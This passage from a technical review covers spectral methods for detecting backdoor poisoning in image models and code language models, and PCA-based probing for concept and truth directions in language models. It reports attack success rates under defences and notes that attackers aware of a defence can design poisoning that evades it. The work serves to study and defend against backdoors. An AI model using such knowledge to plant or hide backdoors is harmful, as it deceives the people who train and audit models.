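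Hayase and colleagues trace the sharp failure between 500 and 250 images, which resembles a detection threshold, to clean activations varying much more in some directions than in others. The activations of poisoned images often differ from the clean ones in a direction with little variance. When this happens, the top singular vector follows ordinary variation among the clean images.

SPECTRE addresses this by whitening the data, or rescaling it so that the clean examples have the same variance in every direction. Estimating a covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions would take far more than 5,000 images, so the method first projects the activations onto at most about 100 leading singular vectors. It then estimates the mean and covariance with estimators that a small number of poisoned examples cannot distort much.

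In the test with one pixel and 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed 124. When it whitened with the ordinary covariance, it removed only 51, presumably because the poisoned images contribute to that covariance and the rescaling shrinks their signal. Without whitening, it removed none.

The results on language models of code are less consistent. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested 252 combinations of attack and defence settings on a task where the model summarises Python functions. Without a defence, all the attacks succeeded every time. When 1% of the training data was poisoned, the average attack success rate was 97.8% with defences that scored examples on fewer than ten singular vectors, and 10.8% with defences that used ten or more.

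We would expect this if a small poisoned group produced a spike that ranked below several patterns in the clean data. At 5% and 10% poisoning, using fewer vectors did slightly better, but the differences were well within the reported uncertainty.

No setting worked best in every case. With 5% poisoning, one attack still succeeded 100% of the time under the usual setting and 4.3% of the time under the best one. But Le and colleagues found the best setting by retraining the model and measuring the attack's success rate, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot do.

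The method detects some attacks poorly. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) replaced secure code in the training data with insecure code that does the same job, and left the written descriptions unchanged. The best F1 score was 0.34, for one of three models when 20% of the data was poisoned. F1 accounts for both missed examples and false alarms, and equals 1 for perfect detection. Flagging the same number of examples at random would have scored about 0.13.

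This is probably because the defence used the output of the model's encoder, which reads only the description. The inputs of poisoned and clean examples therefore don't differ systematically, and Δ may be close to zero. A static analysis tool that scanned the code scored 0.70 on the same data.

*SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses the original score, applying it to each participant's data in federated learning, where several parties train a model without pooling their data. *GradSentry* (2026) instead analyses the gradient of each example, on the grounds that the gradients of poisoned examples spread over more directions than those of clean ones. All such defences depend on assumptions about the attack, and *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that an attacker who knows a defence relies on separation in the activations can design an attack that does not produce it.

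### Concept directions in language models

To study a concept in a language model, researchers often use pairs of prompts that differ mainly in that concept. Subtracting one activation vector from the other removes much of what the prompts share. *Representation Engineering* (2023) takes the first principal component of these differences as the "reading vector" and scores a new activation by its dot product with that vector. Its experiments indicated that pairing can improve results when the two prompts are otherwise similar.

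Pairing also helps in the group-shift calculation, even if the noise in the two prompts is independent. With 512 pairs, or 1,024 activation vectors, the threshold drops from 2.8s to 2.4s. At Δ = 4s, the alignment with the direction rises from 0.375 to 0.44. Any noise the two prompts share cancels, which lowers the threshold further.

Some of the differences need their signs flipped before PCA, because if they all point from "concept absent" to "concept present", they all contain the same shift, and subtracting the mean removes it. *Representation Engineering* alternates the signs for some of its tasks, and *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) flips them at random. One option in the steering toolkit *EasySteer* (2025) applies PCA to the unflipped differences, which can recover the shared shift only if the PCA routine doesn't subtract the mean.

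*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) used a related method to look for a direction that represents truth. The method pairs each question with two opposite answers, one of which is true, and normalises the activations to remove the effect of the answer's wording. The sign of the difference between the two activations should then depend on which answer is true, so the first principal component might separate the two cases without labels. The method often found truth-like features.

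But the method doesn't guarantee that truth is the strongest pattern. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) added a meaningless distinction between the words "banana" and "shed" to the prompts. On one dataset, the first component separated the examples by whether the first answer choice was true, and the second by the planted word. If the planted words had produced a larger shift, a method that takes only the top vector would have found them instead. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that any prominent feature that differs within the pairs can mislead these methods, whether or not it has to do with knowledge.

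Later work on steering gives some reasons to doubt the first principal component, although PCA remains the default in the toolkit *Dialz* (2025). The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) compares PCA with difference in means and other methods. Its PCA results did not differ significantly between using all examples and using only those with the concept. If the top component were the shift between examples with and without the concept, leaving out the examples without it should change the results a great deal. The component therefore seems to reflect something else, although the concept may also vary in strength among the examples that have it.

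Difference in means is now a widely used alternative, but *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes that it approximately isolates a concept only if everything else has a similar average in both groups. If all the positive examples are longer, for instance, the vector will include length.

Unequal variances affect this method too. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) projects activations onto the line between the two group means. In some cases the groups overlap considerably along this line, yet a linear classifier separates them fairly well. This can happen when the activations vary a lot along the line for reasons unrelated to the concept. A good classifier gives less weight to noisy directions, much as whitening does in SPECTRE. The best direction for reading a concept may therefore differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

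### Why the threshold is hard to apply

Real activations have many outlying singular values, and a single high-variance coordinate can produce one. With 1,024 examples and 4,096 coordinates, a coordinate produces its own outlier if its variance is more than three times that of the others. If its variance is more than five times as large, the outlier is larger than the one produced by two balanced groups separated by Δ = 4s. Language models tend to have a few coordinates with values far larger than the rest, so the first principal component may simply point along one of them.

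Rescaling each coordinate to the same variance would fix this problem, but variation shared among many coordinates would still produce outliers. The choice of scale is also partly arbitrary. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* points out that one can stretch a direction in the activations and undo the change in the next layer without changing the network's behaviour. The stretched direction may then become the first principal component.

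The theory for unequal variances can predict thresholds in such cases if the variances are known. Unequal variances usually raise the threshold and sometimes lower it, as *BBP transition and the leading eigenvector of the spiked Wigner model* (2026) shows for symmetric matrices. For activations, however, the variances must be estimated from the same data that may contain the signal.

The examples may not be independent either. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) analyses a model of sequence data with a finite vocabulary. More text repeats the same tokens, so some of the noise never averages out. In that model a weak signal stays undetectable even with unlimited data, whereas the threshold in the group-shift formula falls to zero as n grows.

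No published study appears to have tested the predicted threshold on the activations of a trained network. The closest is *EigenTrack* (2025), which uses the spectra of language-model activations to detect hallucinations and cites the BBP transition as a criterion for separating signal from noise. It treats a true eigenvalue above σ²(1 + √c) and one above σ²(1 + √c)² as equivalent conditions, but only the first is the detection threshold. The second is the bulk edge for observed eigenvalues. Applying it to true eigenvalues would misclassify the spike with θ = 1 and c = 0.25 as noise, even though that spike produces an outlier.

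A simple, direct test would be to add an artificial shift of known length to a chosen fraction of real activations, increase the length step by step, and record when a new outlier appears and how well its singular vectors match the shift and the labels. Repeating this after whitening would show how much of the error comes from unequal variances. The experiments on poisoned data are close to this design, but the network determines the size of the shift, and the reported results are mostly counts of removed images and attack success rates rather than alignments.
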